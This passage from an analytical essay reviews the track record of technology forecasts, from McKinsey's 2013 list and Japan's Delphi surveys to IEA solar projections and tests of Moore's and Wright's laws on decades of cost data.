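McKinsey's list therefore has no clear omission under this rule, partly because its headings are so broad. "Mobile internet" covers ride-hailing, mobile payments and short videos, none of which the researchers had to foresee separately. MIT Technology Review's *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies*, a short comment on the McKinsey list, contrasts the specific technologies in the magazine's own annual list of ten breakthroughs with McKinsey's inclusion of "overall trends" such as the mobile internet and the cloud. It also calls McKinsey's list of rejected technologies perhaps the best part and singles out carbon sequestration as crucial, though McKinsey's doubts about its impact by 2025 were justified.

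Broad headings are less likely to be wrong, but they are also less useful to the reader. An investor who backed "energy storage" in 2013 could have chosen lithium-ion batteries or one of several rival chemistries that failed, and the heading would have been right either way.

### Six choices for the intelligence council

The National Intelligence Council's 2008 list has a longer horizon, 17 years, and a different criterion. Its contractor, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, defined a disruptive technology as one that could noticeably strengthen or weaken, even temporarily, America's geopolitical, military or economic power or its social cohesion. Analysts collected ideas online and in a workshop, grouped and described them, screened them against the council's criteria and chose six technologies.

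Each technology has four scenarios, one for each combination of two uncertainties, such as whether technical progress is fast or slow and whether government support is strong or weak. Some scenarios contain figures and details that help show which one came closest to what happened, though they were not meant as forecasts.

| Technology | From the scenarios or analysis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
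| Biogerontechnology | Doctors treat ageing itself as a medical condition | No approved drug slows human ageing; US life expectancy was 78 in 2005 and 79 in 2024 |
| Energy storage | Hydrogen fuel cells power cars, trains, ships and planes | Batteries took over the market for clean cars; fuel-cell cars remain rare |
| Biofuels | 5% of US transport fuel in the "Stalled" scenario | About 6% |
| Clean coal | Coal supplies nearly two-thirds of US electricity in the "King Coal" scenario | Coal supplies about a sixth |
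| Service robots | Much more autonomous military machines by 2025 | Drones became central to the war in Ukraine, though people still pilot most of them |
| Internet of Things | Connected objects common in homes; walk-through checkouts normal by 2017 | Connected objects are common; walk-through checkouts are rare |

Two of the six, energy storage and the Internet of Things, clearly became important. The analysts deserve partial credit for service robots, because they expected the largest effects to be military and thought truly intelligent robots unlikely by 2025. In one of their scenarios, iRobot, the American maker of robot vacuum cleaners, sells its household business in 2015 under pressure from Chinese competitors. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to be taken over by its Chinese manufacturer. Biogerontechnology and biofuels have had no comparable effect.

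Clean coal shows a flaw in the criterion. The analysts wrote that its success would be disruptive because it would hurt oil exporters, and that its failure would also be disruptive if the world had been counting on it. By that definition, choosing clean coal could hardly turn out wrong. Judged by whether the technology spread, the choice was a miss. The scenario where clean coal does best also has wind and solar supplying no more than 10% of US electricity by 2025, and together they now supply about as much as coal. In the scenario where coal declines, biofuels, solar, wind, tidal and nuclear power replace it. The largest replacement in practice was natural gas, much of it from shale.

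Energy storage, robots and the Internet of Things appear on both the council's list and McKinsey's. McKinsey rejected carbon sequestration, which clean coal depended on, and chose wind, solar and shale instead. Its researchers had five more years of evidence. By 2013 the shale boom was obvious and several large carbon capture projects had run into trouble. Comparing the two lists therefore cannot show whether McKinsey had a better method or just did not have to forecast as far ahead.

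### Forty breakthroughs from a magazine

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) evaluates a larger sample of 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* named as breakthroughs in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. In each of those years, the editors consulted experts and chose ten technologies they expected to "soon have a profound impact on the economy". To test this, Funk looked up each technology's market size, mostly for 2015, in summaries of commercial market reports.

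Four of the 40 picks had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Only data mining passed $100 billion. Another eight had sales of $1 billion to $10 billion, and 21 were below $1 billion. Funk could find no market data for the remaining seven, which included "universal translation", "untangling code" and "enviromatics", and judged the terms too vague or broad to assess. So 10% of all the picks, or 12% of those with data, passed $10 billion.

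Funk also looked for omissions. To count, a technology had to have had no real growth when the magazine made its picks, to have passed $10 billion in sales by 2015, and never to have appeared on the magazine's lists, including the later ones. Searching the business press, he found eight:

| Missed technology | Sales in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Smartphones | $400 billion |
| Cloud computing | $175 billion |
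| Internet of Things | $130 billion |
| Tablet computers | $60 billion |
| Social networking | $24 billion |
| Financial technology | $20 billion |
| E-books (US only) | $15 billion |
| Wearable computing | $14 billion |

Funk lists the eight to show that the magazine missed more large technologies than it picked, and he does not present them as a complete list.

Smartphones and the cloud were enormous businesses by 2015, only two years after McKinsey put them on its list, which suggests they were safe picks.

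Some of Funk's decisions favour the magazine. He searched for "big data" instead of data mining and "smart grid" instead of power grid control because the broader terms turned up more data, and both became hits. Other decisions work against it. He dates smartphones from the iPhone in 2007, although BlackBerry and others were selling phones with email earlier. He does this because he asks when a technology first appeared in the form that later succeeded, a test nobody could have applied in 2003. The boundaries between technologies are also unclear. Funk counts distributed storage as a hit because it became cloud storage, but counts cloud computing as a miss. The magazine picked wireless sensor networks, whose market stayed below $1 billion, but gets no credit for the Internet of Things, which uses them.

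The magazine's picks would also look better if checked later. Natural language processing, which it picked in 2001, had a market of $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's data, and the field later produced ChatGPT. Funk responds to the objection that some picks need more time by arguing that forecasts beyond 10 or 15 years are of little use to most people. That limit is fair for an editor who promised effects "soon", but less fair for a government research agency, which may want to know what will matter in 25 years.

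Funk rates the magazine's forecasts below those that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 for the year 2000. A 2002 review judged more than 40% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts successful, while Funk put the magazine's success rate at 10%. But the reviewers only considered whether the innovations had come about, whereas Funk required $10 billion in sales. As with Kurzweil's scores, much of the gap could come from how the forecasts were scored.

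### Science or components

Funk's explanation, which may be the more valuable part of his study, is that the editors relied on university researchers, who tend to see technology as starting with a scientific advance and ending with a product. Names such as glycomics, metabolomics and T-rays sound like research fields, unlike smartphones and e-books, which sound like things people buy.

Funk instead suggests watching components that are improving quickly and asking which products they will soon make affordable. For decades, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 18 to 24 months. The iPhone with downloadable apps became practical once large amounts of flash memory were cheap, and social networks needed fast internet connections. Funk finds that all four of the magazine's hits and all eight of its omissions depended on better electronics or a better internet. Similarly,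 in the 2002 review, Kahn and Wiener's success rate was highest where the underlying technology was improving rapidly.

The explanation accounts for the successes better than the failures. Several of the magazine's failed picks also came from electronics and computing, including universal memory, airborne networks and flexible transistors, so fast-improving components do not guarantee a large market. Funk also identified the pattern after seeing the results. He treats it as a hypothesis and proposes testing whether forecasts made this way beat those based on science.

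Examples in Funk's own paper allow a small test. As examples for city governments, he contrasts science-based technologies, such as hydrogen vehicles, fusion, magnetic levitation trains and the hyperloop (a proposed train in a near-vacuum tube), with technologies that depend on electronics and the internet, such as ride sharing, mobile payments, drones, driverless vehicles and virtual reality. Eight years later, the second group had done better. Ride sharing and mobile payments were everyday services in much of the world, though ride sharing was already a big business when Funk wrote, and driverless vehicles and virtual reality were still small. In the first group, Hyperloop One, the best-known hyperloop company, had closed.

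McKinsey's hits include batteries and solar panels as well as digital products. Like chips, these are standard items that factories can make by the million and improve with each generation. The robots and driverless cars in its forecast depended on fast-improving chips and sensors, but they also had to cope with streets, warehouses and people, so a forecaster who looked only at the components would have been too optimistic.

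### Gartner's hype cycle

Many companies use a chart called the hype cycle to help choose technologies. The research firm Gartner introduced it in the 1990s and publishes new versions every year. The chart shows expectations for a technology rising to a peak after an initial trigger, falling into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovering more slowly until the technology reaches productive use. Gartner places each technology on the curve and estimates how many years it will take to reach productive use.

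If Gartner's hype cycle is right, technologies should move along its curve in the expected order from year to year. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for this pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not match the firm's reports. They suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of how technologies develop, which would keep the idea of hype but not necessarily Gartner's curve.

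*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few researchers have systematically tested the model with data collected as events unfolded. Some have compared technology rankings or used stand-ins such as web traffic and event attendance, which often fail to capture what people expected at the time. The paper recommends scoring the sentiment of social media posts on a continuous scale. That would measure the mood more directly, although people who post about a new technology are not typical of those who buy it.

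Even if Gartner's hype cycle curve were accurate, it would be of limited help in making a shortlist, because it describes the path of technologies that recover but doesn't predict which ones will. In 2012, 3D television was in its trough, and someone who trusted the curve could have expected a comeback that never happened. To find out how often technologies recover, someone would have to take every technology on Gartner's early charts, including those the firm later dropped, and record how many reached productive use and how long they took.

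## Dating technical breakthroughs

Several studies have each scored dozens or hundreds of dated forecasts. For forecasts looking more than ten years ahead, the success rates range from 14% to 76%. The rates differ partly because some researchers required the event to happen near the stated year, while others only required the technology to exist by then.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

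In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel assess these forecasts for his 2002 review, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, which Funk compared with *Technology Review*'s record.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how experts marked the 100 forecasts. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each one on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 different degrees of wrong. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. This rule is strict when judges disagree. If six judges give a forecast a 2 and the other two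 give it a 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails, even though three-quarters of the panel think it came true.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but none of the other eight fields, which included health, aerospace and transport, did better than 50%.

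Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. If that means they gave each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score is about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65% to 90%. But the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out at 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave the first hundred higher odds than those. In their defence, they also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

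### A window around the stated year

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked whether forecasts got the date right as well as the event. Their rule allows an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38% to 39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did.

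Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, its method and its time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but forecasts from experts had the largest number of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues therefore conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

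The work began as a project for the US Defense Department, which wanted a standard for judging new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts the first sample at 310 verified forecasts. In 2012 Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the article, extended the sample. Analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a theoretical random guess. Mullins also tried to build a model to predict which forecasts were likely to be right, but could not.

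About half of the assessable forecasts in the larger sample were therefore not graded for accuracy. Because it is easier to document that something happened than that it never did, the ungraded half could well contain more failures than the half that the analysts verified.

### Military technology for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied forecasts with horizons of 20 to 30 years. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 (a few were about 2025) from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer. They left out statements they considered too vague and removed qualifiers from the rest, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available".

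A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a complete system in any technologically developed country had passed its tests, gone on sale, or entered operation, even experimentally. Ten senior army scientists judged the statements in their own fields and could give partial credit.

The average score was 0.76. By a second measure, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half true. By a third, at least 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still being funded. The third measure is weak for two reasons: a forecast can pass it when an army keeps funding a technology that doesn't yet work, and the people who applied the measure ran a laboratory that does such research. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, restated the result for the NATO Defense College as "76% or better", depending on the definition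 of accuracy.

Some of the 81 statements were easy to get right. One was that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the Gulf War of 1991. Another was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. At least four were predictions that something would *not* be available, such as battery-driven battlefield vehicles, and one was that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. These resemble Finley's forecasts of "no tornado". *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) notes that the statements also describe features rather than quantities. The forecast that some tank munitions would be laser-guided did not specify their range or how much armour they could penetrate.

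Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the technologies the forecasters missed. They also had no baseline, though one of the earlier studies they cite has something close to one. In 1981, researchers described 18 developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result is probably more than luck, though it covers a single field.

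### How 14% and 76% can both be right

The same forecast can get opposite marks under the two rules. In 1997, experts in Japan's sixth national survey gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock from a body cell. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

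The forecast gave 2015 as the date for livestock cloning, 18 years ahead. Fye's rule allows an error of 5.4 years over that horizon, so the event had to happen between 2010 and 2020. It happened 18 years before the forecast date, so the forecast fails. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the technology only had to exist by 2015, so the forecast gets full marks. The second score would satisfy a ministry that only wanted to know whether livestock cloning was possible, but the first would matter to a regulator who had planned to write the rules around 2010.

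Fye's rule is more lenient toward late events. Suppose someone in 1980 forecast a machine for 2000 and it appeared in 2005. The forecast would succeed under Fye's rule, which would allow a six-year delay, but fail under Kott and Perconti's unless the judges gave partial credit.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives a rough idea of how much the window matters. The study, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, applied Fye's rule to forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 152 (36%) came true within the window, and 236 (56%) came true at some point, on time or not. Dropping the window therefore raises the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

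Partial credit explains little of the remaining gap. If only statements that scored above one half count as hits, Kott and Perconti's result is still 59 out of 81, or 73%. The choice of forecasts seems to matter more. Fye and Mullins used the same window, yet for horizons of more than ten years Fye's success rate was 14% and Mullins's was 36%. Mullins's wider range of subjects does not explain the difference, because her technology forecasts alone had a 37% success rate. Her sample came from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy chose partly for their analytical rigour. Kott and Perconti's list, which is full of armed drones and battlefield computers, could easily differ from an average list by another 20 points.

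### The effect of the horizon

Mullins found no decline in accuracy beyond ten years. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for horizons of 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the drop that Fye and colleagues found. Their better results came from horizons of ten years or less, and Mullins had only 47 forecasts at exactly ten years and none shorter.

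The allowed error also grows with the horizon: a ten-year forecast has to be right to within three years, while a 30-year forecast can be off by nine. If short and long forecasts succeed equally often under this rule, the typical error grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. The 30-year forecast is then much less useful to a company that has to build a factory within three years of a breakthrough, even with the same success rate.

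Both studies report that forecasts are about as likely to be too early as too late. In Mullins's data, this comparison covers only the 236 forecasts that came true, because an event that has not happened has no date to compare. Many of the other 187 forecasts were in effect too early, and some predicted events that will never happen. Readers cannot know in advance which group a forecast belongs to, so it is safer to assume that breakthroughs tend to come later than forecast.

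### Trends against experts

Mullins also compared the forecasts by method. All seven forecasts that combined several methods succeeded, as did one of the eight based on a review of other sources, but both groups are too small to conclude much from. The table shows the results for the other methods.

| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 3 |
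| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 1 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 1 |

The last column shows that the table compares breakthroughs with city populations as much as it compares experts with trends, so the experts' poor results don't establish that asking experts is a poor method. Practically all of the expert forecasts come from one study, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. Some of its forecasts are hard to interpret. One gave 1984 as the date for a light rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, although soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942. About half of the quantitative forecasts are United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly and which governments count.

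Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she put at 21%, but her test does not support this for all of them. She looked for evidence that a method was worse than guessing and counted it as better if she found none. The experts were therefore counted as better even though they scored below the guess. The conclusion is better supported for trend analysis, which scored 42% to 49%.

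Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy but found it hard to learn much from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he calls the random guesses used by both Fye and Mullins unconvincing. He also objects that few forecasters had a strong incentive to be accurate, and that none of the studies experimentally compared rival methods on the same questions.

The RAND forecasts partly fit the idea that experts are better at predicting whether a breakthrough will happen than when. Ten of the 58 forecasts came true within the window, and 19 came true eventually. Those 19 events arrived about six years earlier than forecast on average, so the experts were too cautious about their timing. They were also wrong about the other 39, which did not happen.

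### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest official record. About every five years since 1971, the government has asked experts when they expect several hundred specific developments, called topics, to happen over the next 30 years. In these Delphi surveys, the experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The median answer becomes the forecast date. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149.

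Yokoo, of the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the agency now responsible for the surveys, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been fully or partly realised. The actual year of realisation was often hard to establish, so the panels that assessed the topics did not compare it with the forecast year. A topic forecast for 1985 that came true in 2005 would therefore count as realised.

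Most of the forecasts in the 70% were also only partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) separates full from partial realisation roughly 20 years after each survey. The last column, added here, gives half a point for partial realisation, similar to the partial credit in the military study.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Score with half credit |
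|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% | 53% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% | 46% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

The share of fully realised topics falls from survey to survey. Some topics were not yet due after 20 years, and Yokoo notes that the fully realised share rises with time, while the unrealised share, about 30%, hardly shrinks. The first survey's figures may also be too high because NISTEP assessed only 530 of the 644 topics, those due before 1991 and, apparently, later ones that had already come true. Including these early successes but not the other later topics would raise the share.

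未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) describes a newer check of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including 147 from the fifth that earlier evaluators had rated unrealised. The researchers searched press releases and news reports, consulted a network of experts on unclear cases, and had specialists decide the final ratings. The realisation rate was again about 70%. Topics with unclear definitions counted as "partly realised" if they had come true to some extent, so vague wording improved a topic's chance of a good rating.

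For some topics, the forecast date keeps moving later. In every survey, experts expected a way to stop cancer from spreading within about 15 to 20 years. In the fifth survey, experts expected practical treatments in 2007. By the ninth, in 2010, they expected the technique by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

The surveys can also miss a technology by leaving it out. Two NISTEP researchers, 岸本 and 富澤, searched every survey for topics that mention artificial intelligence and found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025 (*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 2025). The topic lists followed the field's booms and slumps, and the 2010 list came out just before the advances in neural networks that started the current boom.

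RAND returned to long-range forecasting in 2006 with *The Global Technology Revolution 2020*, in which Richard Silberglitt and colleagues picked 16 applications they thought would probably be on the market and in demand by 2020. They included cheap solar power, rural wireless communication, rapid medical tests, wearable computers, hybrid cars, genetically modified crops, quantum cryptography and cheap self-sufficient housing. Nearly all would pass under Kott and Perconti's rule, but some were already on the market when the report came out. Toyota had sold hybrid cars since 1997, farmers had grown modified crops on a large scale since 1996, and companies were already selling quantum cryptography equipment. Under a rule that required widespread use, quantum cryptography and self-sufficient housing would fail, and solar power, which was still expensive in 2006, would earn the most credit.

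### Why computing does better

Forecasts about computing and communication have the best record in most of these studies. Albright's panel judged about 80% of them correct. In the military study, statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87 for accuracy, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In Japan, a high share of topics in information and communication technology were fully realised, while transport and energy had low realisation rates overall.

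Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could see where they were heading. The good results for trend analysis fit this, with the reservations above. However, Albright's judges and the army's only had to say whether something had arrived by the target date, so their results do not show that steady trends help with predicting the exact year. Fye and colleagues, who did check the year, found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data. The field of technology was also not one of the two attributes with a significant effect.

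The computing forecasts may have been easier. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" only required a trend to continue, while nobody had put a human into hibernation. This is compatible with Albright's explanation, but the forecasters would deserve less credit, since a simple trend line would have produced many of the same hits. The divide is also not strictly between information and machinery, since seven of the nine army judges who assessed the forecast of a robotic ground vehicle for scouting gave it full marks.

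Another common explanation is that regulation and physical infrastructure hold other fields back. The reasons the Japanese panels recorded for failed topics support the point about infrastructure more than the one about regulation. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction, and in some cases the most common one. Social obstacles, the closest category to regulation, mattered for particular topics such as the disposal of high-level nuclear waste, which experts had expected by 2009. But technical difficulty was the most frequent reason overall, and the panels cited it for more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health care, one of the most heavily regulated fields. Health and the life sciences also had relatively high rates of full or partial realisation. Regulation could matter more than these figures suggest, because the experts on the panels may notice technical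 problems more readily than legal ones.

Communication forecasts also fail in a typical way, when a rival technology meets the same need first. The experts in Japan's fifth survey expected nearly every country to have joined an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. The first survey, in 1971, had instead described a service, a worldwide computer network for booking travel and hotels, without specifying the type of network. Yokoo lists it as realised, although the experts had expected it by 1980.

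## Projecting price and performance

Many of the computing forecasts that came true only needed an existing trend in cost or speed to continue. Forecasters have two standard rules for projecting such trends, and researchers have tested both on decades of data.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. He eventually settled on two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost or performance changes by the same percentage every year. For a cost that falls by a share r each year:

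cost after t years = cost today × (1 − r)^t

At 10% a year, roughly the pace of solar panels since 1980, a $100 item costs $35 after ten years.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time total production since the first unit doubles. The result is a learning curve:

cost of unit number Q = cost of the first unit × Q^(−b)

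Cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) each time cumulative production doubles, so b = 0.32 means a 20% fall per doubling. After five doublings, cost is 0.8^5, or 33%, of its original level. But cumulative production must grow 32-fold to double five times, which can take as little as three years or as long as thirty.

If total production grows at a steady rate, the two rules give the same forecast. For example, if total production doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is a fall of about 10.6% a year, and both rules put the cost after ten years at 33% of its starting level. This helps explain why the rules are hard to tell apart in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one rule missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

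The choice matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. It can wait for the price to fall if Moore's law holds, but under Wright's law somebody has to buy the expensive early units first. Wright's law also requires the forecaster to predict future production.

### McKinsey's figures for the mid-2020s

The McKinsey Global Institute's 2013 report, whose choice of twelve technologies had mixed results, also projected price and performance. These projections are easier to check than its estimates of economic impact, which run to trillions of dollars.

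It forecast a $100 genome within a decade. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the full cost of sequencing a genome at about $500 in 2022, about five times the forecast. That year the American company Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome, but that price mainly covers materials for customers who sequence in bulk.

McKinsey expected the price of a complete electric-car battery pack to fall from over $500 per kilowatt-hour of storage to roughly $160 by 2025. Car packs averaged $99 that year, according to Energy Central's *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh*. McKinsey's projection was about 1.6 times the actual price, or more than twice after adjusting for inflation. It implied that prices would fall about 10% a year. McKerracher, who heads transport research at the data firm BloombergNEF, shows average pack prices falling 16% a year, from $1,474 in 2010 to $108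 in 2025.

Some of that fall may not last. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop partly to a cheaper battery chemistry, but also to excess factory capacity and fierce competition. Excess capacity and competition can lower prices without lowering production costs, so fitting a learning curve to prices means counting the whole drop as learning.

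McKinsey's best figure was its projection that solar and wind would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2025, provided government policy supported them. The actual share was 17.3%, up from 4.5% in 2015, according to the *Global Electricity Review 2026* from the energy think tank Ember. The condition would have made a miss hard to hold against McKinsey, which could have blamed governments. McKinsey still deserves credit, because most energy forecasters at the time would have considered 16% high.

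### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly underestimated solar power. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes a well-known chart by Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology, in which the agency's successive projections stay roughly flat while actual installations climb. The table compares three of the agency's published figures with Ember's data, in gigawatts (GW) of new capacity.

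| Published | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The world adds just 90 GW of solar a year before growth resumes | 582 GW in 2024 and 647 GW in 2025 |
| 2019 | Five leading markets add about 120 GW of solar a year to 2030 if climate policy tightens | China alone added 378 GW in 2025 |
| 2019 | All renewables together add 1,200 GW between 2019 and 2024 | Solar alone added 582 GW in 2024 |

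The IEA regularly replies that its long-range scenarios are not forecasts. The main one shows where governments' adopted or announced policies would lead. The IEA's 2019 *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* applies this reasoning to solar. Annual installations had been growing by 27% a year. The policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW of new installations a year, so continued growth at that pace would "far outpace established policy goals". The agency added that low costs do not guarantee sales. Onshore wind installations had fallen two years in a row even though wind got cheaper, and solar power loses value as its share grows, because all the panels produce at midday.

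The reply is partly fair, because someone who wants to know what current policy will achieve needs a scenario that holds policy fixed. But policy kept changing. The IEA itself reports that China set a 2020 solar target of 1.8 GW in 2008 and had raised it to 105 GW by the end of 2016. Cheaper panels made higher targets affordable, and those targets lowered panel prices further, so holding policy fixed left out much of the process that was driving growth.

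*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* raises a further problem with the scenarios' logic. If factories kept making 100 GW of panels a year for two decades, the panels would get much cheaper, so it is odd that annual sales would not rise. Also, if policy alone had produced years of exponential growth, it is unclear why keeping the same policies would produce none.

The defence also doesn't cover the third row of the table, because the IEA's *Global solar PV market set for spectacular growth over next 5 years* (2019) presents that figure as a forecast. It doesn't cover the agency's short-range updates either. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reports that the IEA had raised its growth forecast for wind and solar by 25% in six months, and that its figure for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than it had been a year earlier.

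Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* finds that projections by Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, were also consistently too low, so hostility to solar power is a poor explanation for the underestimates.

A simple trend line would have predicted 2025 far better than the IEA did. The world installed 97 GW of solar in 2017, and growth of 27% a year from there gives 656 GW in 2025, close to the actual 647 GW. The match is partly luck. The same line gives 200 GW for 2020, when the actual figure was about 140 GW, so the IEA's forecast would have looked more accurate that year. Installations would have to keep growing by about 27% a year to reach the line's 2030 figure of more than 2,100 GW, but they grew by 11% in 2025.

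The agency's point about midday power may still prove right, since its example concerned India after 2030, but cheap batteries make that less likely. Ember calculates that the batteries installed worldwide in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar generation to other hours of the day.

### How error grows with the horizon

Solar power is one technology, and people talk about it because its trend held. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on a much wider range of technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, beer and milk. They went back to each year in the data and projected the cost forward using only the previous six years of figures. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, with horizons of up to 20 years.

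Their model adds chance to Moore's law. Each year, the logarithm of the cost moves by the usual amount plus a random shock, and the shocks stay in the price. A factory fire that raises costs by 5% this year leaves the whole future path 5% higher, whereas a traditional trend line assumes that costs will return to it. In its simplest version, the average squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to

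τ + τ²/m

where τ is the horizon and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks that pile up after the forecast. The second comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, an error that does more damage the further the forecaster extends the line.

For a technology whose cost typically strays from its trend by 10% in a year, and a trend estimated from five annual changes, the formula gives a typical error of about 12% after one year. This grows to a factor of 1.7 after ten years and 2.7 after 20. The actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were larger because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the typical 20-year error to a factor of about four. The errors shrank steadily as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data to 16 years.

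They also found that the technologies that improve fastest are the least predictable. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the formula gives a middle forecast for 2025 of about $0.25 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from roughly $0.05 to $1.20. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around $0.10 in 2025, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars, which is near the bottom of the range.

DNA sequencing is an extreme case. Its cost had fallen by an average of 57% a year, so the trend from 2013 leads to a $3 genome in 2022. McKinsey's forecast of $100 was much more cautious but still too low. The yearly changes had varied so much that the formula's 95% range for 2022 runs from a fraction of a cent to nearly $20,000. That range included the actual cost but was too wide for a hospital to use in planning a budget.

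The test is biased in favor of extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full period, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become more expensive. Experts did no better on nuclear power, underestimating its costs in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

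### Experts against simple models

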